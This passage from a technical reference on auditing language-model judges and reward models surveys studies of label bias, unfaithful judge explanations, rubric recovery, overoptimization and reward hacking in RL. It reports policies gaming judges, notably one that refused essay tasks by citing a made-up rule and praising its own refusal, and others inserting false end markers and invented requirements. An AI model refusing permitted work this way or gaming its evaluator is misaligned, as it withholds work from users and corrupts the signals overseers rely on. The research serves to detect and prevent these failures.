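A judge's written explanation, however convincing, is weak evidence of why it gave a particular score. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out that language models' outputs often look coherent and plausible even when they are wrong.

A stronger test changes an irrelevant detail and keeps the text the same. In May 2026, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, did this with labels on summaries. A language model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary, and a judge decided which was better or called a tie. Two people who checked 100 of the pairs found no clear winner in 94 and 92 of them. The researchers then varied the labels:

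- **No labels:** the judge sees only the source document and the two summaries.
- **"True" labels:** a label says that summary 1 came from a language model and summary 2 from an older extraction program.
- **Swapped labels:** the same labels, the other way round.
- **Placebo labels:** official-looking badges that carry no information.

The judges were five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, run at temperature zero. Each judged 1,000 pairs in every condition. With an ordinary prompt, they never called a tie, although the prompt allowed ties. The table shows how many times each judge chose summary 1.

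| Judge | No labels | "True" labels | Swapped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Without labels, the judges split their choices almost evenly. Adding labels changed hundreds of verdicts on the same texts, so those verdicts must have depended on something other than the quality of the summaries.

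The counts support the conclusion that irrelevant labels can change verdicts, but they don't establish how. If the judges just preferred whichever summary was labelled as a language model's, swapping the labels should have moved most of their votes to summary 2, but summary 1 still won. The paper's main text reports almost no movement towards the misleading labels, while an appendix treats the same condition as strong evidence that labels influence the judges.

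Tapwal and colleagues also examined explanations in cases where the verdict stayed the same. For Mistral and Llama, roughly a quarter to two-fifths of these explanations leaned towards the language that the label would suggest. For the other three judges, at most about 10% did. The researchers also report that explanations changed a great deal in every model, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure is hard to interpret because 0.5 on their scale already means that two texts are unrelated, and two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should be closer than that.

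### Fixing the evidence before the score

Tapwal and colleagues then tried to stop the judges from choosing first and justifying the choice afterwards. Their method has the judge first write notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, supporting each note with quotations, without giving a verdict. The judge can't change the notes after that, and uses only them to score each criterion from 0 to 5. The sum of the scores determines the verdict.

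The labels had almost no effect on this procedure. Gemma called a tie on 937 of the 1,000 pairs without labels and on 925 with the "true" labels, and split the remaining verdicts almost equally. In another test, the judges gave a verdict with the swapped labels and were then shown the "true" ones. They changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts with the ordinary prompt, and between 5% and 22% when they had settled on the evidence first.

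Asking the judge to consider the same four criteria, without fixing the evidence, helped much less. Mistral called 710 ties without labels but only 76 with them, and with labels it chose summary 1 in 920 of the remaining cases. This version was also the most vulnerable to padding. When the researchers added redundant text to one summary, the share of verdicts in its favour rose by 9 to 14 percentage points, compared with 4 to 11 for the ordinary prompt and at most 2 for the method with fixed evidence. A list of criteria may give the judge more opportunities to reward the extra length.

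The method did very well on these pairs, but a tie was the right answer for most of them, so a judge that called nearly everything a tie would also do well. Such a judge would be useless in GRPO, where equal scores give the policy no learning signal. The near-identical pairs therefore can't show whether fixing the evidence keeps a judge sensitive to real differences. The judges were also small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The order of writing is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because a model that already leans towards one summary could choose quotations that favour it.

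### Influences that the judge never mentions

An explanation can also mislead by omitting what influenced the answer. Tapwal and colleagues describe two studies of models that answered questions after receiving a hint. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models often relied on such hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning, and researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that newer reasoning models also seldom revealed them. These models were answering questions, not judging, but a judge produces its reasons through the same kind of process. *The Silent Judge*, a 2025 workshop paper by Marioriyad and colleagues, examines unacknowledged shortcuts in judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite it as evidence that judges rely on superficial cues instead of the quality of a response.

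Reading a judge's reasons is therefore more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If the reasons given for an 8 are that the answer is long and looks thorough, the developer has a likely fault to investigate, but length may have affected the score even when the reasons don't mention it.

The judge's reasons can also contain warning signs that are missing from its scores. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, for example, anyone who logged the judge's reviews could have seen them getting shorter, even without knowing the correct answers.

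### Recovering a reward model's hidden criteria

A reward model doesn't write reasons for its scores, so an auditor has to infer its preferences. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, March 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to put those preferences into words. The method, Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), searches for a written rubric that leads a language-model judge to make the same choices as the reward model.

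The search needs a collection of prompts, each with two responses. For every pair, the reward model gives a probability $p$ that response 1 is better. A judge with a candidate rubric gives its own probability $q$ for the same pair. The gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

$$\text{KL} = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

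If the reward model is 90% confident in response 1 and the judge is 60% confident, the divergence is about 0.23. If the judge's confidence is 85%, it falls to about 0.01. ARGO looks for the rubric with the lowest average divergence, and repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics, each with criteria, descriptions and a way of scoring.
2. A fixed reasoning judge applies each rubric to the pairs, and the software measures how closely its preferences match the reward model's.
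3. Reinforcement learning makes the rubric-writing model more likely to produce rubrics like the best ones.
4. The system reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the rubric writer's instructions to reflect what worked.

Sodhi and colleagues applied this to reward models trained on the preferences of two groups. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and Population B consisted of experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies.

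The rubrics for the two groups shared many headings but handled trade-offs differently. The ordinary users' rubric put relevance and concrete results, such as code or lists, ahead of accuracy, and valued those results even when they contained minor inaccuracies. It also favoured a confident tone and answers that accepted the user's premise. The experts' rubric favoured answers that gave exactly what the user requested, with few extras, and penalised invented details and false claims of having done something. The groups also saw different prompts and responses, so the contrast doesn't come only from the people.

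If a patient wrongly assumed that ibuprofen was safe with warfarin, a reward model that preferred agreement and confidence might favour an answer that accepted the mistake and confidently suggested a dose. Reviewers could easily miss this preference in a list of scores but would easily see it in a written rubric.

In a separate test, a reward model trained on people's aesthetic preferences compared webpages that had the same content but looked different. In one example it preferred the page with the better layout, although some of that page's buttons were broken. The recovered rubric gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. That is reasonable for a model of aesthetic preferences, but its score would be a poor reward for an agent that builds websites unless another check tested the buttons.

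### What the recovered rubric leaves out

For ordinary users, a judge with an ARGO rubric agreed with the reward model on about 76% of new pairs. Rubrics trained directly on people's original choices reached about 64%, which Sodhi and colleagues attribute to noise in those choices that the reward model smooths out. Guessing would give 50%, and a judge with generic instructions would probably do better than that, so the recovered criteria can't account for all of the 76%.

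The other 24% of pairs remain unexplained. Some may have been so close that neither choice meant much. The judge may have misapplied the rubric, or the reward model's preferences may vary with the subject in ways that one rubric can't express. The reward model may also have a bias that is hard to put into words or that the search never tried. This last possibility is the most troubling for an auditor, because a policy can learn to exploit a flaw that nobody has described.

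A rubric that predicts the reward model's choices may also not describe what causes them. For example, confident answers might score well because they tend to be more specific. A rubric that mentions confidence would then predict the choices but misidentify their cause. The auditor could check this by rewriting an answer in a more hesitant tone, without changing any facts, and scoring both versions with the reward model. ARGO is probably best used as a source of ideas for such tests.

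Early in ARGO's search, the rubrics for the expert population had elaborate rules that capped the total score after certain faults. Later rubrics replaced these rules with percentage weights. The most accurate rubrics, from the last part of training, dropped most of the explicit rules and weights and let the judge combine the criteria. ARGO thus recovered a list of what the reward model seems to reward, but left much of the weighting inside another language model.

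Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear how reliably an edit such as deleting the line about tolerating inaccuracies would produce a better policy. They call for experiments that train a policy against a judge using an edited rubric and measure whether the unwanted behaviour decreases without new problems appearing. These experiments would also need a policy trained on the unedited rubric for comparison. The rubric-based judge disagrees with the original reward model on about a quarter of pairs, so switching to it would change the policy even without the edit.

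ARGO's results so far are for reward models. The method needs only a preference between two responses, so a developer could also apply it to a language model prompted to give an overall score, but it might not work as well.

A developer who wants to audit a judge will need several of these methods, since each has a different blind spot.

| Audit method | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
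| Analysing logged outputs and scores | Features that accompany high scores, and changes during training | Which of several related features the judge responds to, and how it would score unfamiliar outputs |
| Scoring the same output repeatedly | Random variation, and how many scores to average | Any error the judge makes every time |
| Reversing the numbers on the scale | Marks that depend on the numbering and not on the descriptions | Biases that affect both versions equally |
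| Changing the prompt or the judge model | Dependence on design choices, and differences in leniency if correct answers are available | Errors that all the versions share |
| Predicting the overall score from criterion scores | How far the criteria account for the verdict, and which ones the judge ignores | Whether a poor fit comes from noise, missing scores, changing weights or a hidden preference, and whether the criterion scores are sound |
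| Changing an irrelevant detail and keeping the text fixed | Whether that detail affects the verdict or the explanation | Every detail the auditor didn't think to change |
| Reading the judge's reasons | Obvious mistakes, leads for further tests, and declining care | Influences the judge doesn't mention |
| Fixing quoted evidence before scoring | The passages that the score should rest on | Whether the judge chose those passages to suit an existing preference |
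| Recovering a rubric with ARGO | A readable account of what a reward model seems to value | The remaining disagreement, the exact weighting, and whether editing the rubric would change a policy's behaviour |

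## How training finds a judge's errors

An error that an audit turns up may never matter in training, while one that looked minor may end up in nearly every output. To see why, it helps to split a judge's score into parts, as Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) do in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

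Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the output, and $r_{\text{true}}$ is the quality the judge should be measuring. The bias $B$ is whatever the judge adds or subtracts for features unrelated to quality. The noise $\epsilon$ changes each time the judge scores.

If a judge always adds a point for a confident tone, a confident answer about warfarin that deserves a 6 will score near 7 on average. Averaging many scores removes the noise but doesn't correct this error.

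Training does something similar across thousands of different outputs. The noise mostly cancels, but confident answers get their extra point every time, so the policy becomes more confident and the average bias in its scores rises. The policy doesn't need to know anything about the judge for this to happen, because the update rule simply makes above-average outputs more likely. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as the case where this happens without any gain in quality:

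$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[B] > 0 \quad \text{while} \quad \frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{true}}] \le 0$$

where $t$ is the training step and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the policy's outputs. The definition is a little narrow, since it leaves out a policy that improves slightly while the bias in its scores grows a lot. The sum is also a simplification. A judge might overlook factual errors only in long answers, for example, and then the bias depends on the quality. Still, when the researchers added known biases to a judge, the total score and the quality score usually came apart as the equation suggests.

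### Random errors and consistent ones

Training can survive a surprising amount of noise. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems and deliberately corrupted the test results that supplied the reward. In their main experiment they reversed every result in a group with probability $p$, so that wrong programs got the rewards meant for right ones. A reversal flips the sign of every advantage $A$, which makes the average advantage

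$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At a noise rate $p$ of 0.2, the average push on the policy is 60% of its normal size and still in the right direction. At 0.5 it is zero. The trained models' scores stayed within one percentage point of the noise-free result for noise up to 20%, although with so few runs the true loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points. Scores were 2.0 points lower at 30% noise and substantially lower at 40%.

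A judge's noise doesn't usually reverse a whole group at once. When Plesner and colleagues corrupted outputs individually, each with a 10% probability, the final score was about two points lower, though this comes from only two runs. In all these tests, they drew new errors each time a problem came up, so no particular kind of wrong program was rewarded consistently.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested consistent errors. Policies learned to add and subtract decimal numbers, with rewards from a checker that was correct except for one deliberate fault. Random errors only slowed training. A fault that rejected correct answers written in a certain format also only slowed training, because the policy learned to avoid that format.

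Consistent false positives did lasting damage. In one test, the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer the policy gave. Nearly all outputs then earned the same reward, so the policy had little left to learn from, and its accuracy levelled off below that of a policy trained with a correct checker.

In another test, the checker accepted any output that contained a chosen word. When the word was a polite expression of agreement, the policy put it at the start of its answers, and its arithmetic stayed mostly correct. But when the word was the name of a programming language, the policy wrote imitation code with a made-up result, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

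The checker's error rate before training didn't predict which outcome followed. Egashira and colleagues found that a lopsided pattern of accepted near-misses could make accuracy collapse, while a symmetrical pattern with a higher error rate only held it back.

However, consistent errors don't always grow during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on a public set of problems with about three tests each, and trained other copies on the same problems with about a hundred tests each. Some wrong programs pass the smaller sets of tests every time. These weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but after 400 steps the two versions of the main model differed by 0.20 points on new problems, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75. The share of wrong programs that earned a reward didn't grow during training.

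The difference probably arises because some errors can be exploited on more prompts than others. A bug that three tests miss on one problem doesn't help on the next, but a word that the checker always accepts earns a reward on every prompt. A judge's preference for confidence or length is more like the accepted word, because it can raise scores on many prompts.

### Overoptimization curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of this process. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels.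 Finally, they optimized against one of the smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

They did this either with reinforcement learning or with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which an unchanged policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. The researchers call this overoptimization.

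They measured how far the policy had moved with $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the original. These formulas fit the gold score, counted from a starting value of zero:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimization eats into them. Each method has its own values, and $\beta$ gets smaller as the reward model gets larger. For reinforcement learning, setting the slope to zero puts the peak at

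$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.5 for $\beta$, the gold score peaks at about 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7, and the whole gain is gone when $d$ reaches 7.4. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

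Noise alone can't easily explain the fall. If the reward model's score $\hat{X}$ is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, all normally distributed around zero, then the expected quality of an answer with a given score is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X}] = \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}\,\hat{X}$$

When quality and noise vary equally, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality, so quality never falls. Gao and colleagues did observe a fall, and they attribute most of it to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model might keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

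The researchers also thought their GPT-3-series policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the curves are evidence that a policy can exploit a judge without a deliberate strategy. They warned that the formulas might break down for models capable of such a strategy.

Two common remedies did less than a developer might hope. A penalty for moving away from the original policy had about the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers suspected that this depended on their settings. Under simplifying assumptions, the formula implies that replacing the reward model with a freshly trained one $k$ times during training should add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score, but this gain was calculated rather than measured. The returns would also diminish, since going from one reward model to two adds as much as going from two to four.

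Later work has found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact shape. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the problem as persisting across reinforcement learning, direct alignment and selection among finished answers. The baseline in Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment showed the same rise and fall with a language model as the judge.

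Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely optimize with a given amount of preference data. They proved that in a simplified model the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the permitted divergence from the original policy. Beyond a divergence of about $\log M$, further optimization has no more information to work with. Data helps only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ from 2.5 to 3.6. Their measurements fitted this dependence on data closely, but they obtained them by selecting or reweighting finished answers, without training a policy.

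The initial rise isn't guaranteed either. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school maths problems against judges that saw no reference answer. A 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 69% of the larger policy's answers at the start and 90% after 150 steps, while the policy's accuracy went from 61% to 59%. Averaged over repeated runs, none of the 12 combinations of policy and judge improved accuracy by more than four points at any stage. The larger policy gained 5.4 points when the true answers supplied the reward, so the training method could improve it. The smaller policy made no clear gain even with the true answers, so its flat results are weaker evidence about the judges.

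The accepted answers mostly looked like honest attempts. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge scored this answer 0.82 out of 1.

### Which error the policy finds first

A judge may have many weaknesses, and a policy can learn from one only if it sometimes produces the kind of output that triggers it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* builds a prediction on this. It defines a pattern's exposure as the number of rewards the pattern should earn in a training step:

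$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of outputs per step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's outputs that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. With 256 outputs per step, if 2% show a pattern with a false-positive rate of 0.61, those outputs receive about 3.1 rewards per step. If 1% show a pattern with a rate of 0.90, they receive about 2.3. The policy should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge's false-positive rate is higher for the second.

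Language-model judges can accept answers with no content at all. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* tested judges with 14 kinds of worthless answer to maths problems, including strings of symbols, gibberish and bare claims to be correct. It found the weakness even in leading commercial models, although the judges were given the correct answer to each problem.

The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never wrote such answers on its own: only 19 of 174,760 sampled outputs fitted any of the 14 patterns. The researchers planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with worthless answers that fitted the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so every pattern was rare in one version and common in another. This let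 them separate the effect of a pattern's frequency from the effect of how much judges liked it.

To measure exposure before each run, the researchers tested each pattern on the judge with 471 problems and sampled 4,000 outputs from the policy. They then trained the policy for 300 steps with GRPO, using the judge's verdict as the only reward. A hidden program checked whether the answers were actually correct. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when the rate of wrong answers that used it and that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

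The experiment had seven judges and 36 main runs. Four judges each scored three versions of the policy on both hard and easy problems (24 runs), and the other three scored the same versions on hard problems only (nine runs). The last three runs were controls with nothing planted. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the 12.

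Those 12 runs started from three versions of the policy, so they aren't fully independent. Ten additional runs provide a stricter test because the researchers recorded their predictions before training. In six of these, they planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions of which would be exploited first. In the other four, they blocked one pattern with a rule. The table shows how often each measure identified the first pattern exploited.

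| Runs with exploitation | Exposure | False-positive rate alone | Share of outputs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 main runs | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 runs with two planted patterns | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 runs with one pattern blocked | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Exposure has a smaller lead over the false-positive rate alone in identifying which patterns the policy exploits at all. Given one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 runs, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate alone.

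Exposure also roughly predicts when a pattern will be exploited. In the main runs, a pattern had received between 234 and 804 rewards before it counted as exploited, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time this took. For two runs with an exposure of about 3.3, the forecast was about step 80, and exploitation occurred at steps 60 and 50. Both were within the forecast's 90% range but early, because the patterns became more common as they were rewarded.

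The prediction covers only the first exploit. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern later overtook the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. This follows from GRPO calculating each output's advantage relative to its group's average reward. Early in training, the judge accepts about a fifth of all outputs, so a pattern it accepts 61% of the time does much better than average. Once that pattern fills the group, the average is 61%, and only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can gain on it. The policy must also still be producing the second pattern. In one run it had stopped by then, and the first exploit remained dominant.

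How far these results apply depends heavily on the planting. None of the three control runs led to exploitation, which is what exposure predicts. At the natural rate of 19 in 174,760, even a judge that accepted every worthless answer would have rewarded about eight in 300 steps. People don't normally add such answers to fine-tuning data on purpose, though a little contamination is possible. All the evidence comes from one small policy on maths problems with whole-number answers, and a larger model may produce patterns that nobody thought to look for.

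Exposure can also explain why the policies in the study by Wang found exploits without any being planted. Their exploits were ordinary mistakes, which a weak policy makes all the time. In the first steps of training against the 3-billion-parameter judge, about half of the larger policy's outputs were wrong, and the judge accepted about 36% of wrong answers. With 64 outputs a step, that is roughly 11 undeserved rewards per step. These covered many different mistakes, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the exposure of a single pattern. By the last 50 steps, the judge was accepting 78% of the policy's wrong answers. Like this judge, judges of open-ended work usually have no reference answer, so this may be the more realistic case.

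### Why hard prompts matter

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the policy exploited the judge only on hard problems. The original policy had solved these once or twice in eight attempts, compared with five to seven times for the easy problems. The policy exploited the judge on the hard problems in seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty. Some patterns on the easy problems didn't spread despite exposures as high as 9.4.

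Part of the explanation is the size of the advantage. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the outputs in a group of eight and gives each a reward of 1, the formula from the start of this reference gives each accepted output an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

In a group of eight, an output has an advantage of about 2.47 if it is the only one the judge accepts, and about 0.54 if it is one of six. A worthless answer that fools the judge on a hard problem may be the only one accepted in its group, and training then reinforces it more than four times as strongly as it would one of six accepted answers to an easy problem. In the actual runs, the judges accepted about a fifth of outputs on hard problems and nearly two-thirds on easy ones. At those rates, an accepted output's advantage is about 2.6 times as large on a hard problem as on an easy one.

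Competition from honest answers matters as well. A pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other outputs. Up to a constant, its expected advantage is

$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

For a pattern with a false-positive rate of 0.61, this comes to about +0.98 when the judge accepts 21% of all outputs, and about −0.06 when it accepts 64%. On easy problems, the policy does slightly better by solving the problem. Multiplying this quantity by the pattern's share of outputs predicted exploitation in the 24 runs even better than exposure did, with 99.3% success in the same comparison of pairs. Its main advantage was that it explained why common patterns failed to spread on the easy problems.

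Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would reduce but not remove the difference between hard and easy problems. The researchers calculate that an accepted output would still be worth about 0.8 on hard problems and between 0.33 and 0.39 on easy ones. They acknowledge that the hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

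This is awkward for developers because a policy has the most to learn from problems it usually fails. Starting with easier prompts might delay exploitation until the policy can earn rewards by solving problems, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Auditing before training

A developer can estimate exposure by sampling outputs before reinforcement learning begins. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* sampled 4,000 outputs, about 5% as many as one training run produces. If a pattern doesn't appear in any of them, its share of outputs is almost certainly below 0.075%, so its initial exposure would be at most 0.19 rewards a step. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold.

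Testing the judge alone would be less informative than training a policy against it. One judge classified the policy's ordinary answers correctly 97.9% of the time, yet the policy learned to exploit it in all three runs on hard problems. The ordinary answers contained almost none of the patterns that training later made common.

The audit also shows which weakness to fix first, but fixing one weakness may not help much. When the researchers blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, the policy exploited another only 10 or 20 steps later. In two other runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, but the first exploit stayed the same. A developer would do better to rank all the known patterns, fix every one with a high exposure, and measure again. The measurements also need repeating during training, because later exploits depend on how the policy has changed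 by then.

Zhang tested a similar audit on code. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and Zhang counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the stricter ones. These counts predicted well where training would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. However, the rewarded errors did little damage to the policy's performance on new problems, so the counts did not predict harm. The stricter tests were also sometimes wrong. Of the main model's 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them, a closer review confirmed real bugs in only about 48%.

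Both audits relied on something better than the judge to identify its mistakes. For medical advice or short stories, a developer would have to rely on people or a reference judge and miss any errors they share with the training judge. Someone also has to decide which patterns to look for. Worthless answers are easy to recognise, but an audit that looked only for these would not have caught the wrong total of 31 pictures.

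## Whether better judges prevent exploitation

If a policy learns from its judge's mistakes, a developer can try to make the judge more accurate by using a larger model, letting it reason before it scores, combining several judges, or changing how the judge reaches a verdict. The developer can also keep the same judge and limit how the policy changes. Each of these methods has helped in at least one experiment, but the most effective one requires a judge that can solve the task itself.

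### Larger judges

Liu and colleagues tested judge size and reasoning together. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 scores from a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. The trained judges then supplied the rewards for three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The reference judge graded the policies on 1,000 new prompts.

The judges that gave a score immediately all failed in the same way. Most policies ended up with the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the largest didn't prevent the fall. A developer who stopped training at the peak would benefit from a larger judge, but the training reward doesn't show where the peak is.

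### Judges that reason before scoring

The researchers trained their reasoning judges in two stages. A judge first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for getting close to the reference score $s$ with its own score $\hat{s}$:

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

A judge that gave 6 where the reference judge gave 9 would receive a reward of 1 − 9/81, or about 0.89. The second stage mostly taught the judges to finish their answers in a usable format.

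With 4 or 8 billion parameters, these judges looked like a success. The policies again earned almost the maximum from their training judge, but this time the reference judge gave them high scores too. Those scores rose slowly until somewhere between step 700 and step 1,000, and then shot up. (With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policies still got worse in the end, though less severely than without reasoning.)

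Liu and colleagues then read the outputs of the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. When a prompt asked for an essay on personal habits, the policy refused, cited a made-up rule against writing such essays, and praised its own refusal. It used the same strategy in all of the roughly 100 outputs they inspected. In the example they print, the reference judge treated the made-up rule as real and gave the refusal a 9. The judge had already been instructed to penalize outputs designed to win a high score, and further rewording the instructions to target this trick didn't help.

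The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, which compares each answer with a baseline model's on Arena-Hard-V2, a later version of the benchmark that Feuer and colleagues used. On the creative writing prompts, the policy scored 89.6%, between DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). Judged by this ranking alone, an 8-billion-parameter model had become one of the best creative writers available. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, which include software and maths problems. The other two policies scored lower than the first, which the researchers attributed to differences between the starting models.

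Judging outputs in pairs made exploitation worse, if anything. A Llama policy trained with an 8-billion-parameter pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. The policy inserted false signs that the text had ended, praised itself, and added requirements the user had never made. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as genuine, which counted against the other answer.

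### Why agreement didn't predict the outcome

All of these judges had looked good before training. Liu and colleagues measured their agreement with the reference judge on 738 outputs, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The table compares these scores with what happened in training.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' later scores from the reference judge |
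|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric from the reference judge | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, imitating the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, imitating the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |
| 4B, reasoning from reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning from reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Fell |

Policies trained with the highest-agreement judge collapsed, while those trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge with lower agreement did not. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than a point in agreement, yet training with them led to opposite results.

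Part of the explanation is that ordinary language models wrote the test outputs, so most were honest attempts at the task. Agreement on such outputs is weak evidence of how a judge will score a refusal backed by an invented rule, which is the kind of output that training later produced. Wahi encountered a milder version of the problem when tuning judges on small sets of examples. The judges' agreement on those examples substantially overstated their agreement in general.

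The other part of the explanation is probably that a judge trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may also learn to make the same mistakes, so a trick that works on the small judge works on the large one. The other judges had different weaknesses, and the reference judge detected when policies exploited them. If this is right, the rising reference scores partly measured how closely the two judges' weaknesses matched. Liu and colleagues conclude, more favourably, that access to the reference judge's reasoning is essential for training an effective judge. That is true by their standard, a high score from the reference judge, but in the Llama runs that score had stopped measuring quality.

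Longer reasoning helped by the same standard. The researchers trained three 8-billion-parameter judges on reasoning of different lengths:

| Reasoning effort | Average length in tokens | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Policies trained with the low-effort judge reached high training rewards sooner and exploited the judge more severely. The medium-effort judge produced better policies, especially from Qwen2.5, and the high-effort judge produced the best policies on average. This fits the debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which a policy exploited the judge faster when the judge couldn't reason. But the refusals came from a policy whose judge had learned from high-effort reasoning, so more reasoning seems to make a judge harder to fool but not safe to rely on.

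### Several judges at once

A panel of judges should be harder to fool than one judge if its members make different mistakes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on school maths problems, using a hidden answer key to check which answers were actually correct. Qwen3-4B answered each question four times and judged its own answers without the key. It then trained on pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected, to make answers like the accepted one more likely. This method, direct preference optimization, differs from GRPO but also trains the model on the judge's verdicts. The experiment deliberately kept accuracy low by requiring an answer format that left little room for reasoning.

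After two rounds, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. When the pairs were chosen using the answer key instead, accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the judge's scores didn't become inflated.

The gap between the pass rate $p$ and the accuracy $a$ depends on the judge's two kinds of error:

$$p - a = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR}$$

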